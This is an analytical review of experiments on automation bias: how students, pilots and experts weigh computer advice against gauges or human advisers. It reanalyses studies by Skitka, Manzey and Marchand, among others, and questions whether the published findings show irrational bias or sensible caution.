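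Later research has not settled on one trait either. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, people who scored lower on openness relied more on AI advice, which broadly matches Skitka's result for closed-mindedness. But *Trusting the Machine*, a survey of 114 students, found that those readier to trust AI tended to be less conscientious and less neurotic. That is hard to reconcile with her power plant result, since one would expect conscientious people to like order. *Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance* (2025), a study of partly automated cars, found that personality had such small effects that it advised manufacturers against designing the cars around customers' personalities.

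## When do people act on the less reliable source?

People act on the less reliable source mainly when it indicates a fault and responding seems to risk little compared with ignoring a real one. Skitka found this pattern in two more scenario studies, one set in a car and the other in a nuclear power plant. In the aircraft study, both the computer and the gauges indicated that the pilot should shut down an engine. In these two studies, one source indicated a fault that required action, while the other indicated that all was well. Students showed no overall preference for the computer, but they leaned towards whichever source indicated a fault, sometimes when it was the less reliable one. Skitka called this an action bias, although it is far from clear that the students were making a mistake.

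### The car and the reactor

In the car study, 69 students imagined driving home late one evening on a city highway, in a new luxury car with an on-board computer. In one version, the computer repeatedly warns that the engine is overheating because there is no oil pressure, and recommends stopping at once to avoid permanent damage, but the gauges show normal temperature and oil pressure. In the other version, the gauges show a high temperature and a problem with the oil pressure, and the driver knows from the owner's manual that this means stopping immediately. But the computer finds no fault, even when the driver makes it check again.

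Each student read only one version, then made 18 choices between pulling over and driving on. The computer and the gauges were each correct 50%, 80% or 90% of the time. The driver was either in a safe, familiar neighbourhood or in an unsafe part of town.

The reactor study had the same structure as the car study but varied the danger of doing nothing rather than the danger of acting. Its 61 students imagined supervising a shift at a nuclear plant where either the computer or the gauges indicated that the core was overheating because the coolant had stopped flowing, while the other source showed nothing wrong. An emergency shutdown would dump thousands of gallons of water into the core and could leave thousands of residents without electricity for hours. Ignoring a real fault could release harmful radioactivity in half of the choices and posed no health hazard in the other half.

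Skitka wrote that the reactor students also made 18 choices, but her design gives only eight. She had dropped the 50% figure because reliability had stable effects in the first two studies, which left two levels of reliability for the computer, two for the gauges and two levels of risk. The published statistics also fit eight choices per student, not 18. Without the 50% figure, the percentages gave these students less guidance, because the two sources were equally reliable in half of the reactor choices, compared with a third of the car choices, and never differed by more than ten percentage points.

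The two versions of each story also differed in more than which source reported the fault. In the reactor story, the supervisor had been trained to do an emergency shutdown in the version where the gauges showed the problem, but the version where the computer showed it mentioned no such training. A second check confirmed the computer's all-clear, while the gauges' all-clear had no such confirmation. These details could have pushed students in opposite directions, and the study can't separate their effects.

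### Students leaned towards action, not towards the computer

As before, a choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was −0.01 in the car study and 0.04 in the reactor study, so neither showed a lean towards the computer. But these averages combine two groups, and a preference for acting would raise the average in one and lower it in the other. A more direct test is whether students acted more readily on the computer's warning than on the gauges'.

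In the reactor study, students showed no sign of special deference to the computer. They shut down the reactor 68% of the time on the computer's advice and 69% of the time on the gauges'. These percentages come from average scores of 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, where an average of *m* means that students followed the computer in a share (1 + *m*)/2 of their choices. With about 30 students in each group, the figures are compatible with a true difference of up to 13 points either way.

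Students' choices depended on which source reported the fault. They followed the computer 68% of the time when it called for a shutdown and 31% of the time when it indicated that no shutdown was needed (F = 30.87). Judging from the other published F ratios, raising the computer's reliability from 80% to 90% increased the share of choices following it by about 16 points, and the same increase in the gauges' reliability reduced that share by about 14 points. Swapping which source was more reliable would therefore have moved choices by about 30 points, less than the 37-point difference associated with which source called for a shutdown.

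The same statistics allow a rough estimate of how often these students acted on the less reliable source. They shut down the reactor in about 84% of choices when the source reporting the fault was more reliable than the other, 68% when the two were equally reliable, and 53% when it was less reliable. These estimates assume that the effects of reliability and of the call for action add together, which is reasonable because Skitka found no significant interaction between them.

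The action preference was smaller in the car study (F = 14.35). The table gives the results for students whose computer recommended stopping. Each row covers three pairs of reliability figures, averaged over the safe and unsafe neighbourhoods.

| Computer's reliability compared with the gauges' | Share of choices following the computer's advice to stop |
|---|---|
| Higher | 69%, 72% and 80% |
| Equal | 59%, 65% and 66% |
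| Lower | 21%, 33% and 44% |

The reliability percentages influenced these students, who followed the computer in 74% of choices on average when it was the better source and in 33% when it was the worse one. Their tendency to act was most visible when the two sources were tied, where they followed the computer 63% of the time. It was less marked when the reliability percentages differed. Students then stopped against the better source's advice in 33% of choices and drove on against it in 26%.

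In eight of the nine pairs of reliability figures, students were more likely to follow a source if it called for action, but this tendency seems to have had limits. In the ninth pair, the gauges were right 90% of the time and the computer only 50%. Students followed the gauges in 79% of choices when the computer signalled them to stop, and Skitka found that they did so about equally often when the gauges showed the fault.

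Skitka said each version went to half of the students, but the averages behind the table fit a group of 47. Each average must be a whole number divided by the number of students, and 47 is the only group size up to 69 that produces all nine. The other 22 students must then have averaged about −0.31, which means they followed the gauges' warning around 65% of the time, while the 47 followed the computer's warning 57% of the time. If students in the car study preferred either source, it was the gauges, but with groups of this size the difference could easily be due to chance.

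In both studies, students' preference for action depended on the risk. In the car study, students stopped in roughly 70% of choices in the safe neighbourhood but in only about half in the unsafe one, as estimated from the published F ratios. Skitka found no significant preference for action in the unsafe neighbourhood. In the reactor study, students leaned towards a shutdown in both conditions, but more strongly when ignoring a fault could release radioactivity (F = 27.33, corresponding to about 74% of choices) than when it could not (F = 7.05, about 63%).

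Extreme individual scores in the reactor study can't distinguish students who preferred one source from students who gave the same answer every time. Scores were spread almost evenly from −1 to +1, and Skitka cited differences of this kind as evidence that some people systematically prefer automated information and others prefer traditional instruments. But each student saw only one version of the task. A student who shut down the reactor every time would score +1 in the group where the computer reported the fault and −1 in the group where the gauges did, and a student who never shut it down would score the reverse.

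### Was it irrational to prefer action?

Skitka judged these choices by the maximise-reliability rule, as she had in the aircraft study, and called acting against it "a less rational choice from a reliability point of view". That is too harsh as a general verdict on the students, because when one option is to do nothing, the best choice also depends on how common faults are and how the harm from a missed fault compares with the harm from a needless response.

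In a tie, the two conflicting reports are equally reliable and cancel out, so the driver has to decide from the background chance of a fault and how bad each mistake would be. A driver who thinks ruining the engine is much worse than arriving late has good reason to stop in every tie, whichever source reports the problem. Such drivers could make up most of the car students' 63%.

Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, set a stricter test for calling this kind of behaviour a bias. They accept that people often have good reasons to favour action, and call it a bias only when people carry that preference into situations where those reasons do not apply. In their surveys, people who could help one of two environmental sites chose to improve one rather than prevent the other from getting worse, although which site counted as improved and which as preserved depended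 on arbitrary wording. Unlike in the car and reactor stories, the consequences could not justify the preference.

Biologists make a similar argument about the body's defences. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains why pain, anxiety and vomiting so often occur when there is no real danger. A well-regulated system should produce many false alarms when the threat is uncertain, responding does little harm, and failing to respond to a real threat could be disastrous. Pulling over in a safe neighbourhood fits these conditions quite well. So does shutting down a reactor that might otherwise release radioactivity, if a few hours without electricity count as a minor harm in comparison.

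The strongest evidence that the students were weighing the consequences of each mistake comes from comparing the three scenarios. In the aircraft study, a distant airport made both possible mistakes worse by the same amount, and distance had no effect on the average choice. In the other two scenarios, the risk made only one mistake worse, and students took more care to avoid that one. They stopped less often in the unsafe neighbourhood and shut down more often under the threat of radiation. A general preference for action would not explain why the neighbourhood affected their choices.

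In her conclusions, Skitka illustrated how automated aids ignore context with the example of a computer that tells a driver to pull over regardless of whether the neighbourhood is safe. If a good decision should take the neighbourhood into account, then students who stopped in safe areas and hesitated in unsafe ones were doing what she wanted operators to do.

More recently, *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) included this asymmetry in a simulation of a medical expert for whom missing a disease is worse than diagnosing one that isn't there. The simulated expert is more willing to accept advice that contradicts their own judgment if the advice is that the disease is present than if it is that the disease is absent. In the simulation, this difference results from one error being worse than the other and not from a defect in the expert's reasoning, though the simulation can't show how real doctors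 behave.

The students may have responded to the costs in the right direction and still acted too often or not often enough. Suppose there is a real fault in one situation in ten. An 80% reliable computer reports that the reactor is overheating, 90% reliable gauges show nothing wrong, and the two make independent errors. Shutting down is then the better choice if a missed fault is more than about 20 times as bad as the shutdown. Many people would consider a release of radioactivity much worse than that, and by their standards the students who kept the reactor running made the wrong choice.

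If the chance of a fault beforehand is one in a thousand, missing it has to be about 2,250 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown to justify shutting down. That is arguable for a serious release, but much less so in the condition with no health hazard, where students still shut down in nearly two thirds of choices. They may have reasoned that an overheated core would put the plant out of action for far longer than an emergency shutdown, or they may not have believed that an overheating reactor could be harmless. They may also have overestimated how often reactors overheat, because the story gave them one that might be overheating. That would be an error, but it wouldn't come from preferring action for its own sake.

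Research on other decisions gives another reason to doubt that people generally prefer acting to doing nothing. Psychologists have more often reported the opposite, an omission bias, in which people judge harm caused by acting more severely than the same harm caused by failing to act. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes the standard test, which comes from Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. In it, a disease kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine gives complete protection, but its side effects kill between 0 and 10 in 10,000 of the children who receive it. Many people refuse the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease.

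Doing nothing also usually means keeping things as they are, so Ritov and Baron ran three further experiments to separate reluctance to act from preference for the status quo. According to *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance*, people avoided acting whether or not the action would change the status quo. When both options required action or neither did, they showed no consistent preference for the status quo. Continuing to drive and leaving a reactor running are both omissions that preserve the status quo, so from these findings we would expect students to carry on. They leaned the other way, which suggests that something in the stories outweighed the usual reluctance to act.

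The consequences of acting wrongly could explain the difference. A parent who accepts the vaccine risks killing a child who would otherwise have lived, whereas a supervisor who shuts down a healthy reactor causes a power cut. The stories also made action look like the normal response to a warning by mentioning an owner's manual, a training course or a computer's recommendation. A supervisor who wrongly ignored such a warning would find that hard to defend. Caution therefore better explains most of the students' behaviour, although Skitka didn't measure how they weighed the consequences or how likely they thought a fault was.

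### How to tell caution from a preference for action

One way to test whether people prefer to intervene is to keep the possible outcomes the same and change which one requires action. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) did this with a dilemma in which a self-driving car had to kill either a pedestrian or its passenger. In the first study, the car was heading for the pedestrian and could swerve to kill the passenger. In the second, it was heading for a barrier that would kill the passenger, and swerving would kill the pedestrian. If people preferred to intervene, more of them should have sacrificed the pedestrian in the second study than in the first.

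The change made little difference. About a quarter of participants in each study chose to sacrifice the pedestrian. Among the 1,212 people in the combined analysis, the odds of doing so were 0.87 times as high in the second study as in the first, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 1.16, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. Frank and colleagues concluded that people had a preference about who should be harmed, not about whether the car should change course.

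A reactor scenario could use the same reversal. The plant would start to shut down after any warning, and the supervisor would have to press a button to keep it running. Students who want to avoid radiation would let it shut down, while students who like to take action would press the button. In Skitka's version, both groups shut down the reactor, so their answers look the same.

This would still not show whether cautious students were too cautious. The vaccine test can identify an error because both choices risk the same harm, a child's death, so anyone who wants to minimise deaths should switch at a known point. In the car and reactor stories, the two harms differ in kind, and an experimenter has to put a value on each. Suppose students know that 10% of warnings like this one involve a real fault, and that they lose 10 points for missing a fault and 1 point for stopping needlessly. They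 should stop whenever the probability of a fault is above 9%:

- If the source reporting the fault is 90% reliable and the other 80%, the probability is 20%, and they should stop.
- If both are 80% reliable, it is 10%, and they should still stop.
- If the source reporting the fault is 80% reliable and the other 90%, it is about 5%, and they should drive on.

Students who stop in the third case as often as in the first two are stopping too readily. If the penalty for a missed fault then falls to 2 points, the threshold for stopping rises to 33% and students should drive on in all three cases. Those who were merely cautious would do so, while those who prefer action would keep stopping.

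Losing points is a poor substitute for ruining an engine or causing a radioactive leak, so researchers can instead ask people for their own estimates. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a version of this method on AI systems. Each problem states how bad it would be to act needlessly and to fail to act when needed. The language model first estimates the probability of the event without being shown the decision. In a fresh conversation, it receives the same evidence and gives both a probability and a choice. The researchers can check whether the choice follows from the model's own probability estimate.

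An experimenter studying people would also have to ask them how bad each mistake seems. Suppose a supervisor puts the chance of a fault at 20%. Shutting down the reactor is consistent with that estimate if the supervisor thinks a missed fault is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary shutdown. If the supervisor thinks it is only twice as harmful, the chance of a fault would have to be above 33% to justify a shutdown, so shutting down at 20% conflicts with the supervisor's own figures. It would be best to collect the estimates in a separate session, since people who have just decided to act may raise their estimates to justify the decision.

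A measure from alarm research would help to distinguish an action preference from trust in the computer. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) separates compliance, how people respond to an alarm, from reliance, how they respond to a signal that all is well. Researchers can express each as a cutoff, the amount of evidence of a fault that a person requires before acting, and compare it with the cutoff that would give the best results. Someone with an action preference would set the cutoff too low whichever source reported the fault. Someone who trusted the computer too much would lower it too far after the computer's alarms and raise it too far after its all-clears.

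The closest evidence comes from the alarm experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty. When at least half of the alarms were false, few students responded to nearly all of them. Most people therefore do not seem to favour action strongly under those conditions, though these students had only one alarm system and no second source to contradict it.

They also had practice with the alarm, unlike Skitka's students, who never found out whether a stop or a shutdown had been unnecessary. Experiencing false alarms can make people less willing to respond. In the second experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, which included warnings on roads with no hazard, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable. Several earlier driving studies also found that drivers complied less with systems that gave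 more false alarms, but others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. A driver who had already stopped for three false alarms might answer the car scenario differently.

Caution about missing a fault poorly explains the commission errors in Skitka's flight simulator, which first led her to suspect a preference for action. In the first simulator study, everyone who had the aid correctly recalled afterwards that the gauges were always right. If a gauge that is never wrong reads normal, there is no fault, so even a very high penalty for missing one gives no reason to respond. The students who pressed the button either hadn't taken in the reading, didn't act on what they knew about the gauges, or felt some pull towards responding that didn't come from sensibly weighing the consequences.

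## Why do people still follow wrong automated advice in live tasks?

Some people do not check the advice, and others look at the evidence against it without taking it in. Experiments that recorded what people looked at have found both, but hardly any cases in which someone knew that the evidence contradicted the machine and followed the machine anyway. Skitka had no such records for her flight simulator experiment. In her scenario studies, students who could see both sources showed no overall preference for the computer, so she concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to check the advice.

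### What happened in the simulator

The first simulator study compared students who had the automated aid with students who had only the gauges and the map. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes and had to respond to 100 events. The aid handled 88 of these correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Of the 39 students whose results Skitka reported, nine followed all six and one followed none.

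The aid still raised the average score from 83.68 to 88.67 out of 100. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than students who didn't. On the other 12, they gave about six fewer. A student who obeyed the aid every time would have scored 88, about the same as the average with the aid. Students with the aid could have done better by checking the gauge or the map after each message and trusting what they saw.

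On average, participants underrated the aid, so overrating it can't explain why they didn't check the gauges. Someone who thinks the aid's instructions are wrong nearly one time in five, and knows the gauges are always right, has good reason to check them.

Students' attitudes to the aid did predict their errors. Those who felt they could leave responsibility for events to the aid followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), as did those who felt it made their responses more accurate (0.59). Skitka wrote that students who considered the aid more reliable made fewer errors, but her table shows the opposite. Students who thought wrong instructions were more frequent followed fewer of them (−0.44), as one would expect. The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done instead of why they did it.

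The second study tried several remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other watched the instruments and did multiplication problems. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. The experimenters told some crews that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. They told a third group that they must check and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

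Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt reduced either kind of error. Crews who were taught about the errors followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for crews who were only ordered to check and 3.84 for crews who knew they could check. Skitka reported a strong effect of training (F = 12.80), but her averages and standard deviations imply an F ratio of just under 4 if the three groups were the same size. With an F ratio that low, the lesson probably helped compared with the ordinary instructions, but it is unclear whether it worked better than the order alone.

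Even after the lesson, crews followed 43% of the wrong instructions. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result fits that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", but her training seems to have reduced commission errors.

### Skitka's argument by elimination

The scenarios' evidence against discounting may not apply to the simulator, because the two settings differed in several other ways that could matter. In the simulator, students had to keep a marker on a moving target, and a gauge that went into the red stayed there for ten seconds at most. The scenarios included no other task. They also repeated both reliability figures with every choice, whereas the simulator students heard about the gauges' accuracy before they started and then flew for over an hour. By the time the aid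 gave a wrong instruction, many of them had already pressed the right button dozens of times on its advice. That practice could have made following the aid a habit, which people could not acquire by reading a scenario.

Neither setting had real consequences, so their absence can't explain the difference. The gauges' accuracy can't explain it either. The gauges were always right in the simulator and at most 90% reliable in the aircraft scenario, so the simulator students had more reason to believe them.

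Workload is a more plausible cause, but it is not enough by itself. The students without the aid had the same joystick task and still responded to 97% of the events that the aid failed to announce to the others. Students with the aid may have skipped the gauges to save attention for the joystick, but they did not track the target significantly better, and they found the session just as difficult.

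The simulator also provides a little evidence about reminders. The "Verify" prompt appeared at the moment of decision, as the percentages did in the scenarios, but it made no difference. However, it only reminded students to check and didn't tell them how often the aid was wrong. A better test would display the two reliability figures beside each message. If commission errors then disappeared, failure to look could not have been the whole problem, because the students would still have had to look at the gauge themselves.

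### What people had looked at when they made the error

Manzey and colleagues tested more directly whether people failed to check, by recording their clicks in a life-support simulation. In their first experiment, 42 engineering students worked with one of three versions of a diagnostic aid. The experimenters had trained them for several hours, told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check every diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

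Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed it correctly. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped at least one reading needed to tell that the aid was wrong, as the failure-to-check account predicts. The other 11 had opened all of those readings.

The time those 11 spent suggests they missed the contradiction rather than noticed and discounted it. Students who caught the aid's mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because it didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who accepted the diagnosis spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

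In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this interpretation by stopping the simulation straight after the decision and asking students what they had seen. Of 88 students, 11 accepted a wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened every reading they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed, and three of these remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

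Incomplete checking accounts for 13 of the 29 commission errors in the two experiments, which is enough to take Skitka's explanation seriously but not to accept it as the only one. It seems rare for people to knowingly discount readings that contradict the advice, although the evidence for this comes from the memories of just 11 people. A student who noticed the low flow, decided that it didn't matter and later remembered it as normal would be counted as not having taken it in. But poor recall was much less common among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis. Only four of them failed to remember all the readings they had checked.

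Training that reduced either omission or commission errors has so far not reduced the other kind. It should have if both were lapses of vigilance, as Skitka concluded. Her training seemed to reduce commission errors but not omission errors. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found the reverse with 24 participants in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). Participants who had experienced the aid missing faults during training later made fewer omission errors, but they followed wrong diagnoses as often as those who had only been told that the aid might fail.

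People may learn to guard against the particular failure they have met. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of these students accepted it, compared with 20.4% of those who had never seen it fail. This reduction is larger than the one from Skitka's training, although the tasks were very different.

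### Does a stated reliability figure stop people checking?

In most of these experiments, people knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber (2020) told some participants that a system was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, and told the rest nothing about its reliability. The 36 participants judged cases of possible financial fraud, first alone and then with the system, which highlighted the important sources of information. The researchers also measured where they looked.

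Only the people who believed the system was 100% reliable followed it consistently. They looked at half as many sources as before, took half as long, and typically classified every case correctly. In the other three groups, the system had little effect on where people looked, and they were right less often than the system, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

These people relied too little on the aid. Skitka's account would be doubtful if an imperfect aid could never make people check less, but Starke and Baber's study doesn't establish that, because its groups had only about nine people each and Skitka's students had to handle a joystick while they judged each message. People who had no reliability figure also kept looking as much as those who had one. A stated figure below 100% may therefore not be what keeps people checking, and its absence may not be what stopped the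 simulator students from checking.

### Does the effort of checking matter?

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students checked slightly less when checking was harder. For faults they could confirm with two readings, they completed 97.6% of the necessary checks. This fell to 93.1% for faults that took three or four readings, and to 91.1% for faults that also required them to adjust the system and watch the result. Checking of these hardest faults fell most among students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they approved it. They usually opened the readings but skipped the adjustments.

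In a much larger experiment, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI. The original study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), shows that the extra effort was in correcting mistakes, not in checking for them, so the result doesn't confirm that the effort of checking is to blame.

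Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put errors in some of them. Participants could see the table while they judged whether the figure was correct. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

People who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections than people who only had to mark an error. They let more of the AI's errors through but also rejected fewer of its correct figures, and they were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the other group. The requirement made people more willing to agree with the AI, but that doesn't mean they checked less carefully. It may have discouraged some people from objecting on a hunch.

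Many of the errors participants missed were also hard to recognise. They caught 82% of the figures with mistakes such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count. Checking more carefully would not have helped someone who didn't understand the rules.

The Safety Report also mentions that people with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected it less. This finding came from the 1,230 participants who had answered a questionnaire a week earlier. More sceptical participants accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This looks more like misplaced trust than laziness, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. But Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, and they labelled every suggestion as AI, so the experiment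 can't show whether people would have treated a colleague's figures differently.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they regard as a kind of negligence, people act on an automated message, or on the absence of one, without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, people do so even though they are aware of that evidence. The strong form involves deference, which the researchers define as treating another's judgement as more authoritative simply because of where it comes from.

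They count evidence as accessible if someone with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. An operator with an impossible workload would therefore not be biased. That exception doesn't cover Skitka's simulator students, because the gauges were on the screen and students without the aid noticed nearly everything. Many of their commission errors were probably weak automation bias, as Skitka believed, but some could have been strong automation bias, since there is no record of what the students looked at.

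The scenarios could detect only the strong form of automation bias, because everyone had read the contradictory evidence before choosing. The aircraft students wrongly sided with the gauges about as often as with the computer, so on average they did not show this strong bias.

People who have no reliability figures may still follow wrong advice because they trust computers. Jovchevski and colleagues cite earlier work by Skitka's group in which people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow recommendations that contradicted information in plain view. In Skitka's 2000 study, where finding the contradictory information took more vigilance, the same belief was only weakly related to commission errors. Beliefs about computers may matter most when advice is easy to check, while attention may matter most when checking is hard.

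The four students who opened the right readings but could not report them were apparently unaware that the readings contradicted the machine's advice, so they neither neglected to check nor knowingly deferred to the machine. A rule that operators must open certain readings before they act would have made no difference to them.

Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of strong automation bias is *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, they abandoned their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. The change corrected a wrong answer 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The researchers counted the 38 harmful changes,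 about 7% of the assisted estimates, as automation bias. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that the experts may have deferred sensibly because they were unsure of their own estimates. They reply that trust should be judged by whether it matches the system's actual abilities, however confident people are in their own estimates. They describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. An AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data included few people with such incomes, but accepts the rating because the AI has usually been right.

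The loan officer does seem to be making a mistake, because he has a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case. But a pathologist who has no such reason, and who knows that the AI is generally more accurate, should often switch to its answer and will sometimes be wrong as a result. A pilot who is right to follow a computer over less reliable gauges will also sometimes make errors. The pathology study's method would count all of these errors as automation bias.

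Comparing the harmful changes with the helpful ones is fairer, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance. To show that the experts relied on the AI too much, the researchers would have to compare the experts' results with what the experts could have achieved by following it more selectively or less often.

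## Do people follow the more reliable adviser when one is a person?

People usually follow the more reliable adviser, but when reliability doesn't settle the choice, they tend to side with the person, which is the opposite of automation bias. The main evidence is a French experiment with military airmen. It resembles Skitka's aircraft study, except that the alternative to the machine was a human adviser instead of gauges.

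Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, recruited 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons. The airmen imagined flying a close air support mission, an attack on enemy targets near friendly troops. A joint terminal attack controller (a soldier who guides the aircraft from the ground) and an autonomous drone equipped with AI helped them find the target. On each trial, the two advisers supplied satellite images of different places that both matched the target's description, and the airman had to click on the image he thought was right.

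Each adviser's reliability was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, shown as a percentage and on a gauge. Each of the 16 combinations of reliabilities came up four times, making 64 trials. The airmen had five seconds for each choice, to put them under strong time pressure, and they never found out whether they had picked the right image.

The researchers expected the experienced airmen to favour the AI when the two figures were equal, because some earlier studies had found more automation bias among older and more experienced people. They expected the students to split evenly.

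### What the airmen chose

| Adviser with the higher figure | Trials per airman | Students' choices for the human | Experienced airmen's choices for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 24 | 76% | 89% |
| Neither | 16 | 60% | 71% |
| AI | 24 | 37% | 28% |

The stated reliability figures influenced choices the most. When the human was listed as more reliable instead of the AI, the share of choices for the human rose by 39 percentage points among the students and 61 among the experienced airmen.

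When the two advisers were equally reliable, the experienced airmen clearly preferred the human. The students' 60% did not differ significantly from an even split (p = 0.07). In both groups, the lean was about as strong when both advisers were 20% reliable as when both were 90% reliable.

The experienced airmen's mistakes also favoured the human. They followed a less reliable human in 28% of trials but a less reliable AI in only 11%. For the students, the figures were 37% and 24%. In Skitka's written aircraft scenario, where the gauges had the lower reliability figure as often as the computer did, Skitka's students made mistakes that favoured the gauges and the computer about equally.

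These mistakes don't show up in the overall total. The experienced airmen chose the human in about 62% of all trials, almost exactly as often as someone would if they always followed the adviser with the higher reliability figure and chose the human in every tie.

Marchand and colleagues found that airmen in both groups were more likely to follow the better adviser when it was the human. They reported the difference as significant (F = 9.56), but the significance level is unreliable because their test treated each man's two averages as if they came from two different men.

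The airmen followed the AI more often when its lead in reliability was larger, but they followed the human about as often with a 20-point lead as with a larger one. The published statistics imply that they chose the AI over the human in about 61% of trials when the AI led by 20 points, and in about 71% when it led by 30 points or more.

Individuals differed widely around these averages. If every student had been equally likely to follow the human when the human was more reliable, chance would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 9 points. The published t-test implies about 33, which is possible only if some students followed the less reliable AI in most of those trials. By the same reasoning, some men in both groups must have mostly followed the human when the AI was more reliable.

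According to the paper's abstract, the experienced airmen preferred the human more strongly than the students did. That may be true, but the difference between the groups in the ties was not significant (p = 0.08), and the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from almost zero to about 24 points.

### Was siding with the controller a mistake?

When the two advisers were equally reliable, following the controller did not make an airman less likely to be right. Following a less reliable controller is harder to defend, but the airmen may have doubted the figures. The instructions called each figure a reliability index without explaining that it was the share of occasions on which the adviser was right. The figures also changed from trial to trial, so the controller might be 20% reliable in one and 90% in the next. An airman who found this implausible might have relied on what he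 already knew. The experienced men had all taken part in real close air support missions, whereas the drone was part of a future air combat system.

The airmen could also look at the images. The researchers had designed each pair so that people would be equally likely to choose either image, but one may still have looked more like the target to a particular airman. It could then be sensible to choose that image even if the other came from the higher-rated adviser. Such choices would make the airmen seem less responsive to the reliability figures than they were, but shouldn't make them favour the human controller unless the controller happened to have the more convincing images.

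A reliability of 20% is particularly hard to interpret. When two advisers disagree, one of them must be right if there are only two possible targets, but both can be wrong if there are many. Suppose there are many, and the advisers err independently and hardly ever pick the same wrong place. When two 20% advisers disagree, there is a 67% chance that neither image shows the target, compared with only 5% for two 90% advisers.

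The adviser with the higher figure is still more likely to be right, so the maximise-reliability rule holds. A real pilot with two 20% advisers should probably attack neither target, but the experiment did not offer that option. Being forced to choose between two bad images can't explain why participants favoured the human, because they did so at least as much when both advisers were 90% reliable.

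The experiment also can't show why the two groups differed. The students were 20 to 28 years old and the experienced airmen 29 to 46, so every experienced man was older than every student. Marchand and colleagues suggest that squadron training may have made the experienced men behave more alike, and that having flown such missions may have given them a different sense of the risks. Comparing young and older pilots with the same amount of operational experience would help to separate the effects of age and experience. All 74 participants were men, and the results may not apply to women or to people outside the armed forces.

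Marchand and colleagues conclude that their experiment found no automation bias, and suggest that the bias may be weakening as technology changes. The first conclusion is fair for the average airman, but the second goes well beyond the data. Their experiment differed from Skitka's aircraft study in the machine, the participants and the use of a human adviser in place of gauges, and any of these could explain the different result. To test whether attitudes to automation have changed, researchers would have to repeat the old comparison with people today, or give the same airmen both an AI drone and a more basic automated aid.

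### Advisers whose reliability people have to judge for themselves

A human adviser also had an advantage when researchers described each adviser's expertise in words. In *Who's the real expert here?*, Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019) asked participants to choose a route for a military convoy with help from a human and an automated adviser. Participants trusted the human more, unless the automated adviser was described as far more expert. Similarly, the airmen were more willing to follow the AI once its lead was large.

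When advisers are only described in words, people have to guess how accurate each one is, and the same description may suggest different levels of accuracy for a person and a machine. Marchand and colleagues argue that this explains the convoy result, because people see an expert human as more expert than an expert machine. If so, participants who followed the human did so because they believed the human was more accurate, and they may have been right. Stating each adviser's accuracy as a percentage largely removes this ambiguity, if people believe the percentages.

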